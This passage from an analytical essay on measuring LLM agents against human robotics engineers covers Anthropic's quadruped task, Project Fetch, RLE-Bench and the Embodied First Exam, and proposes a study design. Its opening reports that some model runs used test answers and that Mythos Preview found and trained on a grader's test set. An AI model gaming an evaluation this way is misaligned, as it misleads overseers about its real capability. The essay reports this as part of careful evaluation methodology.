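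The highest score is also the most likely to come from cheating. On a forecasting task in the same suite, two of Sonnet 4.6's runs beat the threshold after using the test answers, and Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs and reports no cheating on the quadruped task. People checked all of Mythos Preview's top-scoring runs.

The four hours are harder to interpret. The cards don't specify how many experts there were, how much experience they had with legged robots, whether anyone timed them, or whether the four hours include waiting for policies to train, which can take up much of the working day. For some other tasks in the suite, Anthropic calls the hours an estimate. Someone who trains walking robots for a living might reuse an old reward function and reach the threshold in an hour, while an equally good engineer from another field might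 need a day.

Scores above the threshold can't be converted into hours, because the quadruped task has only one reference point, at four hours, and the time needed may not rise in proportion to the score. In the suite's task on speeding up low-level code, for example, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up to about 8 hours and a 300-fold one to about 40. Mythos Preview's 2.57 therefore doesn't stand for ten hours of work. Four hours is also a short job in this field, where CaP-X's engineers spent two to three weeks on peg insertion alone.

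### From safety evidence to a saturated test

Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic used the suite to help rule this out, because a model that fails at short research tasks probably can't do that job. A high score meant only that the company needed other evidence.

The tasks still worked as intended for Opus 4, which was well below the threshold on most of them. All four researchers who assessed it said it couldn't replace a junior colleague. Opus 4.5 passed most of the tasks, but Anthropic still concluded that it fell short of the safety threshold, partly because none of the 18 staff in a survey thought it could do a junior researcher's whole job. According to the card, the tasks cover short pieces of a junior researcher's day but not the long projects that make up the full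 role.

With Opus 4.6, the staff survey became the main evidence. Five of the 16 respondents first answered that a replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card describes no follow-up with the other eleven, so the follow-up could only lower the count.

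In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also announced that it was discontinuing the suite containing the quadruped task. The Sonnet 4.6 card, from the same month, still reported a quadruped score, and so did the Mythos Preview card in April, though only for comparison with earlier models. Anthropic appears to have dropped the task since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has no section on task-based evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has one, but the only task with its own entry there is training a language model.

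### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment on a physical robot. In August 2025, the organisers randomly divided eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, at that time Opus 4.1. The other had the internet and each other. Each team had a day to make a robot dog bring back a beach ball, in three phases:

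1. People steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller.
2. They connected their own computers to its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), wrote a program to steer it, and fetched the ball with that program.
3. They wrote software for the robot to track its own position, detect the ball and fetch it without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Only the Claude team got its robot to detect the ball, and neither robot fetched it unaided. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took 181 minutes in total and the other team took 361, as Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*.

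Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. The unassisted team believed some incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest connection method too early. They still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers gave them a hint. Once the unassisted team had a video feed, they wrote their control program and worked out the robot's position faster than the Claude team did.

Completion times don't reflect some differences in quality. The Claude team's program took longer to write but streamed live video from the robot. The other team had to steer using occasional still images. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as steering the robot with typed English commands.

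These results come from one team in each condition. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had an even chance of being faster. The hint probably narrowed the gap between the teams, but the choice of participants probably widened it, because everyone on the unassisted team used Claude daily at work and had just lost access to it. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI.

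### Help and autonomy

A comparison of assisted and unassisted people measures how much a model adds to what those people can already do, not what the model can do alone. Before Project Fetch, the organisers checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks by itself, and it got stuck on the first step, connecting to the robot. The same model then helped a team finish in half the time an unassisted team took, so the people must have supplied something it lacked.

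Ilie and colleagues later tested a newer model, Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model did the rest of the work in all three runs.

| | Four tasks that both teams finished | The same four plus ball detection |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished |
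| Team with Claude (Opus 4.1) | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

This is a direct comparison between people and an agent, and the difference is too large to be due to luck. But the people were learning to use an unfamiliar robot. An engineer who used the same model of robot every week would already know how to connect to it, which took the unassisted team much of its day. The 19-fold and 38-fold advantages over the two teams therefore don't show how Opus 4.7 compares with a robotics engineer.

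On the final task, the result depends on which people the model is compared with. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but lacked the control to bring it back. Both human teams had also failed, so the model ties with them. Ilie and colleagues add that a coworker with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the model loses to that person.

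The robot could also already walk. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved developing a low-level movement policy, the skill that the quadruped training task is meant to test. When Anthropic published the team study in November 2025, it said its simulated tests had shown that Claude couldn't yet handle that training task autonomously. The Opus 4.5 system card, published the same month, reported a median run above the threshold.

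### How the connection to the robot changes the result

As in CaP-X, scores also depend on how much of the control problem someone else has already solved. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen models on simulated robots with several control interfaces. Depending on the interface, a model chose forces or movements at each step, wrote a Python controller, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, or gave high-level commands to a pretrained policy.

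Opus 4.6's performance depended on how it controlled the quadruped. When it set the motors directly, it could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. With a ready-made walking policy, it could complete simple navigation tasks.

The differences were just as large for a robot arm doing kitchen tasks. When models moved the gripper themselves, the best one, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. Every model did far better when it supervised a VLA that proposed each movement. But on the 40 standard tasks, every pairing of a model with the VLA did worse than the VLA alone, because the supervising models overrode good suggestions. The strongest supervisors improved the result only on new tasks that the VLA couldn't do.

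Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper's camera image to look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this small tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

The reinforcement-learning interface is the closest to the system-card task. The model had one graphics processor and four hours to get a quadruped or humanoid to stand up, and it wrote the reward, designed the network and set the training schedule. The four-hour limit covered the agent's whole session, including training, and is unrelated to the four hours of human effort in the system cards. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies, and Claude models improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. But on simpler control problems, nearly all the models did better by writing a controller in Python than by training a policy.

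Opus 4.6's median run beat the expert threshold in the system card. In a different task, where the quadruped's starting positions included lying on its back, the model never got it to stand. Together, the results show that the threshold covers a narrow skill.

Some of the results are also best cases, because the simulator paused while a model chose the next motor command. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second, but the models produced roughly one every three to five seconds.

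No humans attempted these tasks for comparison, and a human score would also depend on the interface. In Project Fetch, people learned to nudge the ball to its target with a handheld controller, but hardly anyone would be able to make a robot stand by typing in the forces for its twelve joints.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

Anthropic could apply a threshold set in expert hours to each new model without recruiting anyone. Using hours also puts quadruped training on the same scale as forecasting or code optimisation. But that scale is only as accurate as the original estimate, which outsiders can't check.

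Project Fetch is easier to interpret than a figure for expert hours because the organisers watched people work and could see why the unassisted team was slow. But two teams are too few to estimate how much people vary, and beginners' results can't serve as a baseline for engineers. The study needed more teams, some of them with robotics experience. RE-Bench, a larger study of AI-research tasks, comes closer to that design. It tested many experts and gave people and agents the same time limits.

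## RLE-Bench and the Embodied First Exam: engineering tests with no human score

RLE-Bench and *Embodied First Exam* cover far more of a robot engineer's job than Anthropic's quadruped task, but they rank agents only against each other. RLE-Bench (Ma and colleagues, September 2026) has 51 tasks, from operating a kitchen robot to designing a machine. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) has 1,156 tasks on 47 robots. GPT-6 Astra leads both. It scored 73.4 on the first and passed 33.6% or 77.5% of the main tests on the second, depending on how much of the simulator it could see. These figures can't be read as a share of what a qualified engineer would score, because neither ranking includes an engineer.

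### Budgets, artifacts and a private verifier

An RLE-Bench task has two phases. In development, the agent gets written instructions, a simulator, and a budget that limits its time, computing power and, on some tasks, the number of steps the robot can take. It must produce an artifact in a specified form, such as a trained network, a controller program or a design file. In evaluation, a separate program called the verifier runs the artifact in private test scenes and scores it. Ma and colleagues turned off web search so that agents couldn't look up solutions.

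The tasks form nine families and four workflows. The last two columns of the table average the published family scores.

| Workflow | Task families | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive control | Kitchen tasks, kitchen tools for other agents, table-top puzzles | 35 | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Policy learning | Humanoid motion tracking, small VLAs | 9 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
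| Perception and estimation | Locating a pushed block, emptying a bin | 5 | 82.0 | 64.7 |
| Mechanical design | A mobile base, gravity compensation for teleoperation arms | 2 | 57.9 | 52.7 |

The basic kitchen tasks come with three levels of help, an idea partly inspired by CaP-X. Ready-made tools for perception and grasping raised most models' scores, but GPT-6 Astra did well without them and occasionally did worse with them.

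Another family of kitchen tasks tests whether an agent's work is useful to other agents. The first agent practises three activities, then writes perception functions, controllers and a manual. Five fresh agents receive only this package, and each gets one attempt at a related task that the first agent never practised. The first agent's score depends entirely on how far those five get.

### What 73.4 measures

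The overall score, called the RLE Index, is an average of averages:

family score = sum of its task scores / number of tasks

workflow score = sum of its family scores / number of families

RLE Index = sum of the four workflow scores / 4

GPT-6 Astra's average score is (82.3 + 71.4 + 82.0 + 57.9)/4 = 73.4. Claude Fable 5.1 came second of the 11 agents with 64.0.

Averaging in this order stops the 30 kitchen tasks from dominating the index, but it gives a few other tasks heavy weight. Each of the two mechanical design tasks accounts for 12.5% of the index, compared with about 0.6% for each kitchen task. A plain average over all 51 tasks would widen GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 from 9 points to 15, with scores of 79.3 and 64.6. On policy learning, the workflow closest to Eureka and RoboCoach-Bench, the two models score almost the same.

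The index isn't a success rate, because most tasks reward more than success. In one task, the agent writes a program that moves loose steel brackets from a bin to a conveyor. GPT-6 Astra's program cleared every bracket from all eight test bins but scored 92.6, because it moved about 9 parts a minute and full marks require 15. On the basic kitchen tasks, the score is

s × [0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − d/50,000)]

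where s is the share of five test trials that succeed and d is the number of robot steps the agent used in development. An agent that succeeds every time after using half its steps gets 0.90, or 90 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100.

The 73.4 is measured against full marks, which can mean perfect success, the best result mathematically possible, or a speed the designers chose, depending on the task. It is not a percentage of human ability. In the motion-tracking family, a humanoid must copy recorded movements such as dancing and sprinting, and the scoring thresholds for four of the five recordings are still provisional. If the team tightened them, scores could fall without any change in the policies. A competent engineer might score 95 on one family and 40 on another, and we can't tell from the index.

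The index ranks the agents, but each score comes from a single selected run per task, so small gaps between agents could easily be luck.

Neither benchmark's paper covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results for both on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. With partial credit included, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and fully succeeded in 43. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The 71.0 is not comparable to RLE-Bench's 73.4 because the tasks and scoring are different.

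### Training a small VLA under hidden disturbances

The nanoVLA family in RLE-Bench comes closest to the everyday work of a robot-learning engineer. The agent has four hours and one data-centre GPU to develop a small VLA. It starts with demonstrations and a pretrained network for processing images, but no policy or training code. The agent chooses the architecture, how the policy handles instructions, and the training method.

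The agent submits one Python file, which the verifier runs from scratch with about 30 minutes for training. The verifier then tests the resulting policy on 225 to 500 episodes, depending on the task, and the score is the plain success rate. The agent can't submit a network it has already trained, so it can't pick the luckiest one from its own session.

The family has four tasks, two on RoboTwin and two on LIBERO, the table-top collection on which LIBERO-PRO is based. On each platform, one task tests the policy under ordinary conditions, and the other adds disturbances that the agent never sees during development.

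While working, the agent could send its policy to an evaluation service and receive a success rate, its development score. In 29 of 36 sessions (which would be nine of the 11 agents on four tasks), the submitted version did better than the first one evaluated, and most of the improvement came early. Beating a first attempt is easy, and picking the best of several versions inflates the development score. But on the two ordinary tasks, the final development scores were within 5 points of the official ones.

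Under the hidden disturbances, official scores were 19 points below development scores on LIBERO and 41 points below on RoboTwin. With at least 225 test episodes per policy, the standard error of a success rate is no more than about 3 points, so chance can't explain these drops. The service measured success only without the disturbances, and the agents improved what it measured. Several agents built their own disturbances, but none eliminated the drop.

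The 41-point drop doesn't measure poor engineering alone, however. A policy trained for half an hour without disturbances would probably succeed less often when disturbed, whoever wrote the code. An experienced engineer with the same four hours might have lost 10 points or 40. The result shows much more clearly that development scores can mislead, including in studies where an agent develops a policy and reports its results on the same kind of scene.

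Most agents had similar scores on this family of four tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best average, 65.4, and nine of the 11 agents scored above 48. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 10 points below GPT-6 Astra, but its runs across the whole benchmark cost about 1% as much.

### A mobile base with no credit for static stability

In one mechanical design task, the agent has two hours to design a wheeled base that can carry any of three commercial robot arms. With each arm, the robot must reach 12 points on a shelf while holding a load. The verifier checks the design's structure, use of material, stability at rest and in motion, and performance at the shelf. Each check uses only the result from the worst of the three arms.

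Most designs passed the structural checks, but all 11 agents scored zero for static stability. GPT-6 Astra's design earned full marks for structure and 92% of the marks for the shelf task, for an overall score of 61.3. Claude Opus 4.8's design had by far the best stability in motion but scored only 15 overall, the cap for designs that fail a basic check.

Ma and colleagues conclude that agents can meet the visible objectives while overlooking physical consequences, such as instability under a load. That seems likely, since the instructions listed all the required properties. But every competitor scored zero, which could also mean that the requirement was impossible to meet. Under the worst-arm rule, a base could be stable with two of the arms and still score zero. The paper includes drawings of a reference design, and that design's stability score would have shown whether the requirement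 was achievable.

### Three settings in the Embodied First Exam

In the Embodied First Exam, the agent chooses how to control the robot. It can send movements one at a time, write a program, or train a policy. Wang and colleagues adapted 26 existing collections of tasks and built nine new ones, with activities such as untying knots, assembling furniture and playing badminton. A task can have up to three settings:

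- In the Standard Setting, the agent receives camera images and joint readings and usually can't restart the task. The simulation pauses between its commands.
- The Realtime Setting is the same, except that the simulation keeps running.
- In the Privileged Setting, the agent can read the exact state of every object and reset the simulator without limit. It usually submits a recording of the robot's movements, which the verifier replays in a fresh copy of the scene.

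The table shows five of the eight agents.

| Agent | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |

These rates apply to a core set of 456 hard tasks. To create it, Wang and colleagues removed tasks that they judged easy or that a screening model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. Agents would therefore do better on the full exam. The 33.6% and the 77.5% also cover different sets of tasks. On the 391 tasks with both settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 30% with sensors alone and 77.5% with full access.

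The harness affects the pass rate here too. GPT-6 Astra passed 34% of the Standard tests in Codex but only 22% in Claude Code. Each agent made one attempt per test, so some differences on individual tasks could disappear on a second attempt.

### Why full simulator access isn't a human baseline

Wang and colleagues describe the Privileged result as an approximate upper bound. An agent that knows exactly where everything is and can retry without limit should do at least as well as the same agent without those advantages. The bound is approximate because it holds across a set of tasks but can fail on individual ones. GPT-6 Astra failed four tasks with full access that it passed with sensors alone, and Gemini 4 Argon did the same on 18 tasks.

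Each agent also has its own bound. On the same 391 tasks, it is 77.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.5% for Qwen3.8 Max, so it can't be a fixed limit on what is possible or a measure of human performance. With full access, 327 of those tasks (84%) were passed by at least one of the eight agents. A person steering the robot, or an engineer writing its controller, might pass more than that or far fewer.

To find out what full access contributes, the team tested its two advantages separately with GPT-6 Astra. The baseline success rate was 28%, slightly below the 30% above because some of these runs used the Realtime Setting. A tool for looking up the exact state of objects alone raised the rate to 45%. Unlimited resets alone, with the option to save and restore the simulator's state, raised it to 53%. Both together raised it to 68%.

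Saved states let the agent repeat a difficult step without redoing the whole task. When it had resets but no exact object states, only 14% of its successes came in the first episode, while 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state. Much of the improvement therefore depends on restoring saved states, which isn't possible with a physical robot. An engineer can put a dropped part back on the table, but can't return the robot and the part to the exact state they were in just before the drop.

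### Tuning controllers and training soccer players

For most of the exam, the right human baseline would be a robot operator, not an engineer. Agents trained a policy in only six of 1,489 attempts sampled from all three settings. In the Standard Setting, they sent movements directly in 61% of the sampled attempts.

RoboEngineer, one of the new suites, tests engineering more directly. Its 30 tasks, 15 of them in the core set, involve drones, a car and legged robots. The agent tunes a controller in one simulator, then deploys it to a second whose dynamics differ in ways the agent isn't told about. It uses feedback from the deployment to revise the controller and select a final version, which the verifier scores on new episodes.

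This is similar to moving a controller from simulation to a physical robot. The agent can learn from the mismatch, whereas nanoVLA's agents got no feedback on the disturbances. But RoboEngineer has no Privileged tests, so the suite closest to engineering doesn't even have an upper bound.

In a soccer task, the agent decides for itself whether to train a policy. It has four hours to prepare two humanoid robots for a match against a team that uses a learned policy. It controls the robots joint by joint, so it first has to make them walk. One version provides a GPU, a reinforcement-learning library, copies of the match for training, and an example of training a walking policy. The other provides only CPUs.

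| Standard and Realtime attempts | With graphics processor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
| Scored a goal | 9 | 3 |
| Won | 4 | 0 |

All four winners used a policy they had trained. GPT-6 Astra, for example, combined trained walking and ball-control policies with hand-written tactics and won 10–8. Without the graphics processor, it wrote and tuned a gait by hand, its robots fell 59 times, and it lost 3–13.

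The agents clearly chose different methods in the two versions. The evidence that training leads to wins is weaker. The difference between four wins in 20 attempts and none in 20 could be chance even if the attempts were independent (p = 0.11), and they weren't, because the same models played several times. The versions also differ in several ways, so Wang and colleagues can't say which difference mattered.

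With full simulator access, agents won five of 16 matches, including three without a graphics processor. All five winners reused the opponent's walking network, which was available in the simulator's files. That may be a sensible shortcut, but it means the supposed upper bound on this task partly measures access to someone else's finished policy.

### What can stand in for a person

Reference solutions help check that a task works. The Embodied First Exam has full reference solutions for 686 tasks, partial ones for 78 and none for 392. Where a solution exists, the task must pass with it, and every task must fail when the robot does nothing. These checks protect against impossible goals and broken success rules. But a reference solution doesn't show how long its author took, which could be ten minutes or a month, and it might rely on information that an agent in the Standard Setting doesn't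 have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that each of the 392 tasks without a solution can be solved in every setting, so some of GPT-6 Astra's failures may be on tasks that nobody could pass.

Expert solutions can also help researchers analyse failures. *CodeActionBench* uses successful expert runs to help define where the robot's hand should be at each stage of a task. Researchers can use these checkpoints to tell an agent that never reached the object from one that dropped it at the end. The checkpoints don't affect the ranking, which doesn't include the experts' runs.

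A supplied baseline can show how much an agent improved on its starting point. For the motion-tracking family, RLE-Bench includes reinforcement-learning code that trains a policy in an hour. Running that code unmodified through the private verifier would give a platform reference like the one RoboCoach-Bench uses, with the same limits as evidence about human performance. The published ranking doesn't include this reference.

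A mathematical optimum shows how much an agent could still improve. In one RLE-Bench puzzle, the agent must use a balance to find the one heavy cube among nine. Two weighings are enough if the first compares two groups of three and the second compares two cubes from the group that must contain the heavy one. An agent that succeeds with two weighings gets full marks, and one that needs three gets 67. The optimum doesn't depend on who took part, but it also doesn't show how the agent compares with people. Plenty of people could solve the cube puzzle in two weighings, but even a skilled person might fall well short of the optimum on the harder task of stacking four blocks to stick out as far as possible over an edge.

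None of these substitutes shows how long a person would take, how much engineers differ, or when an engineer would abandon a failing approach. CaP-X's comparison with expert programs has problems, but the paper at least describes who wrote the programs and how long the work took.

Some human scores would be easy to collect. In a demonstration outside the exam's ranking, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 used simple movement commands to make a physical robot arm guide a metal loop along a bent wire. A trial ended if the loop touched the wire. GPT-6 Astra covered 65% of the wire on average in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, while Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 62.5%. A few people could play the same game with the same commands in an afternoon, and their scores would show whether 94% is impressive by comparison.

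## What a fair comparison with human engineers requires

A few people playing the wire game for an afternoon would give a fair baseline for steering a robot. Engineering skill is harder to compare, because results also depend on the starting code, computing power, hours and number of tries. None of the robotics studies covered so far keeps all four the same for humans and LLM agents.

| Case | Human reference | People tested for the study | Time and computing power | Information and tools | Attempts and choice of run | Hidden evaluation |
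|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Rewards supplied with the benchmarks | No | Human hours unknown; under a day on eight GPUs per search | Same training settings, tuned for the human rewards | One human reward; best of up to 400 | No, the search used the deciding measure |
| CaP-X, one-shot levels | Scripts by seven of the authors | Yes | Hours to three weeks; one draft | Same functions, but only people could run their code | One debugged script; average of 100 drafts | No, people debugged on the tested tasks |
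| RoboCoach-Bench, simulation | Published platform code | No | Reference training time unknown; fixed limits for agents | Same starting code on 21 of 32 tasks | Code run as supplied; best version from a search | None reported |
| RoboCoach-Bench, physical robots | Configuration prepared by engineers | Yes, but hours unknown | Equal computing budgets | Same starting VLA on two of four tasks | Human revisions unknown; agent kept its best checkpoint | None reported |
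| ENPIRE | Published time for PLD | No | Two hours on one robot; 40 minutes on eight | Agents started from PLD's training system | 86 ideas in one charted run | No, one detector gave both reward and score |
| Anthropic's quadruped | Score equated with four expert hours | Not explained | Limited training budget for the model | Not reported | Best of up to 30 runs, often with a median | None reported |
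| Project Fetch | Two teams new to robotics | Yes | One day; no shared limit for the model alone | Same robot | One run per team; average of three for the model | No |
| RLE-Bench | None | No | Fixed budgets for agents | No web search | One selected run per task | Yes |
| Embodied First Exam | None | No | Agents only | Sensors alone or full simulator access | One attempt per test | In some suites |

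The studies that tested people have no hidden evaluation, and RLE-Bench, which has the strictest one, tested nobody.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

If nobody attempts the task for the study, the human score comes from code that someone wrote for another purpose, like the 12% for standing up a peg. Having people attempt the task solves this only if they are the right people for the question. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to decide whether to compare a machine with novices, experts or both. Project Fetch tested newcomers, so its results don't show how Claude compares with a roboticist. Cowley and colleagues also say that participants shouldn't belong to the research team. All seven of CaP-X's programmers co-wrote the paper, and they probably knew the benchmark better than an outside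 engineer would.

A fair comparison requires testing more than one person. Cowley and colleagues criticise an image-classification study for claiming that its program was better than humans after testing a single annotator. The hand-built flow chart in the Graph-as-Policy study has the same weakness, because a second expert might have done much better or worse.

A comparison can also mislead when people and models have different tools. Psychologists separate performance, the score someone gets, from competence, the ability behind it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* warns that performance may not reflect competence when people and machines take a test under different conditions. In CaP-X's one-shot levels, only the people could run their programs, so the gap in scores probably overstates the gap in ability.

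Human engineers and agents also need the same starting point. Han and colleagues describe how to compare two "improvers", their term for anything that turns experience into a better policy, which can be an engineer. Both improvers start with the same policy, work within the same resource limits and face an independent test. ENPIRE's agents started with PLD's training system, so their result depends partly on PLD's design.

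Han and colleagues propose two ways to compare engineers with LLM agents. Giving both the same recorded data tests how well they use it, while letting each collect their own also tests how well they choose experiments. An engineer who does worse than the agent on the same data might do better when collecting their own, by spotting which failure to investigate.

Human engineers and LLM agents also need the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. Otherwise the comparison sets one side's luckiest run against the other's typical run, as when Anthropic reports a model's best quadruped score against a fixed threshold.

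A weak harness can also handicap the agent, much as recruiting novices would handicap the humans. Lei and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in different harnesses on 45 RoboTwin tasks and measured average success rates from 8% to 59%, with their own harness doing best. A study that compared engineers with GPT-5.2 in the weakest harness would show very little about the model.

Without a hidden evaluation, whoever fits the practice scenes most closely can win. RLE-Bench's agents lost 41 points on RoboTwin when tested with disturbances they had never seen. The finished policies should also run on identical episodes, as they did when Xiao and colleagues compared agent-written scripts with an existing VLA in a kitchen simulator. They saved a list of 40 combinations of random seed, kitchen layout and visual style and ran both methods on it, so neither got an easier set of kitchens. In a contest between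 developers, the organisers should generate the list after development ends.

### A checklist for human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, has a section on human baselines that applies equally well to robotics. Most of the following list comes from that section and the advice of Cowley and colleagues. The last two items are additions for engineering tasks.

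- How many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the organisers recruited them.
- What resources they could use during the test.
- Whether a pilot checked that people understood the task and that the pay was fair.
- The average human score and its spread, calculated in the same way as the model's, or a reason for using a different measure.
- Every known difference between the human test and the AI test.
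- Time taken and types of error, as well as the main score.
- If nobody took the test, why a human comparison was inappropriate or impractical, and what other reference point readers can use, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.
- The starting code, the number of training runs, and the GPU and robot hours each side used.
- The rule each side followed in choosing its final policy, and when it adopted that rule.

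CaP-X meets several of these requirements, while the system cards behind the quadruped threshold meet almost none.

### Why the budget decides the answer

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published RE-Bench in 2024. Its seven tasks come from AI research, but the work resembles robot learning because an expert or agent writes code, runs it, reads a score and revises. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and 82% of the attempts scored above zero. Whether the experts or the agents scored higher depended on how much time both had.

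| Time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours in total, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Someone who looked only at the two-hour result would conclude that agents were far ahead. The agents date from 2024, and people would very probably need longer to overtake current ones. But the result of any comparison at a single time limit could still depend on which limit the organisers chose.

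The agents used long budgets mainly by making many short attempts and keeping the best. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task in half an hour. Eight hours allow 16 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

Repeated attempts help only if the agent can recognise the successful one and the attempts fail independently. A model that misreads the task in the same way every time gains almost nothing from its sixteenth try. A person may have no result to show after two hours of reading code, then use what they learned to build something much better by evening.

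Testing more may help agents in robotics too. On the nanoVLA tasks, Ma and colleagues found that agents that requested more test episodes during development tended to get higher official scores. But this could also be because better agents test more.

In robot learning, the length of a training run limits how much an agent gains from writing code quickly. Suppose a person needs an hour to revise the code and an agent needs five minutes, each has one GPU, and neither works while a policy trains. If training takes five minutes, the person can complete 11 rounds of revision and training in 12 hours, and the agent can complete 72. If training takes two hours, the person can complete four rounds and the agent five. An agent could therefore have a large advantage on small simulated tasks and hardly any on large VLAs, even if its ideas were equally good on both.

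Two newer studies compare agents with people in related fields, but neither gives them the same amount of time. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) presents Iris, an agent system that had 12 hours for each of the 75 tasks in MLE-Bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Iris won a medal on 64.9% of the tasks, and 76.0% of its entries beat the median human score. The human scores come from people who entered the original competitions. They often had weeks or months, but nobody recorded how much of that time they used, so the median entrant may have spent only a weekend on the problem.

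*Buildrix* (2026) compares agents with engineers on eight tasks in building engineering, such as predicting how many people will occupy a building the next day. The engineers averaged 84 points and the agents 78. An agent's run took nine minutes on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 working hours per task. The agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks. On two of those, the engineer scored low because the organisers had set the passing threshold close to the engineer's own result, so those two tasks are weak evidence of relative skill. The study has 143 agent runs but apparently only one engineer's result per task, so it can't measure how much engineers vary.

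### Which budget to hold equal

Giving human engineers and LLM agents equal hours shows who can deliver a policy sooner, and giving them equal budgets shows which is better value for money. Giving them equal GPU or robot time shows who learns more from each experiment, which matters most to a laboratory with few machines.

These choices can lead to very different comparisons. In *Buildrix*, the average cost of an agent's run ranged from $0.20 to $1.22, depending on the task. Assuming an engineer earns $100 an hour, one hour's wage would pay for between about 80 and 500 runs. If the agent and the engineer instead had equal time, an agent making nine-minute runs one after another would complete about 53 in an eight-hour day. In ENPIRE's comparison with PLD, the agents took less elapsed time but used more robot-hours, so the result reverses depending on which is measured.

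For robot learning, it makes most sense to limit both elapsed hours and machine use. Otherwise an agent could train on dozens of GPUs in parallel to get around a limit on hours, or an engineer could think for a month between runs without exceeding a limit on GPU time. Money and human labour are harder to equalise, because prices change and people charge different rates, but a study can report both.

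RLE-Bench's method of measuring simulator use would also work for a human engineer. In its basic kitchen tasks, each reset and each robot action counts as one step toward a limit of 50,000, and observations don't count. The total is stored in a protected record.

Plotting scores over time is more useful than reporting a score at a single time limit. Engineers and agents could each save their preferred policy after one, two, four and eight hours, and the organisers could later score all the saved policies on hidden episodes. Plotting these scores against hours, GPU time and cost would show where people overtake agents, if they do. A laboratory with a two-hour deadline and one with a week could then draw different conclusions from the same study. Ma and colleagues already plot each agent's best development score over its four-hour nanoVLA session. Adding human engineers to that plot, with hidden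 scores at each point, would give readers most of what they need.

### A study design with numbers

The following study would be large by the standards of this field, but within reach of a well-funded laboratory.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Eight in simulation, half with reinforcement learning and half with imitation learning |
| People | 32 engineers with at least two years of robot-learning experience, none from the research team, each doing one task |
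| Agents | One model and harness, fixed in advance, with eight independent runs per task |
| Budget per run | Eight hours, one GPU and the same number of simulator steps |
| Materials | The same starting code, demonstrations and offline documentation, with no web search |
| Evaluation | Saved policies from four points in time, each tested on 200 new episodes with unseen disturbances |

The organisers also have to decide whether the engineers may use AI assistants. Banning assistants lets the study compare human skill with an agent's, but engineers who normally work with one will do worse than usual, as probably happened to the unassisted team in Project Fetch. A laboratory deciding whether to hand work over to an agent needs to know whether an engineer working with the agent still does better than the agent alone, and the study can test this by allowing assistants. Testing engineers under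 both conditions would require another group.

With H human runs and A agent runs spread evenly over the tasks, the smallest gap in average success rate that the study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is roughly

2.8 × √(s²/H + s²/A)

where s is the standard deviation between runs on the same task. No published study gives s for robot-learning engineers, so a pilot would have to estimate it. A guess of 25 percentage points seems reasonable, since the seven agents' final scores on RoboCoach-Bench's peg insertion had a standard deviation of 21. The 200 test episodes add very little to that. With 32 human runs and 64 agent runs, the smallest detectable gap is about 15 points. It falls to 9 if s is 15 points, and rises to 21 if s is 35.

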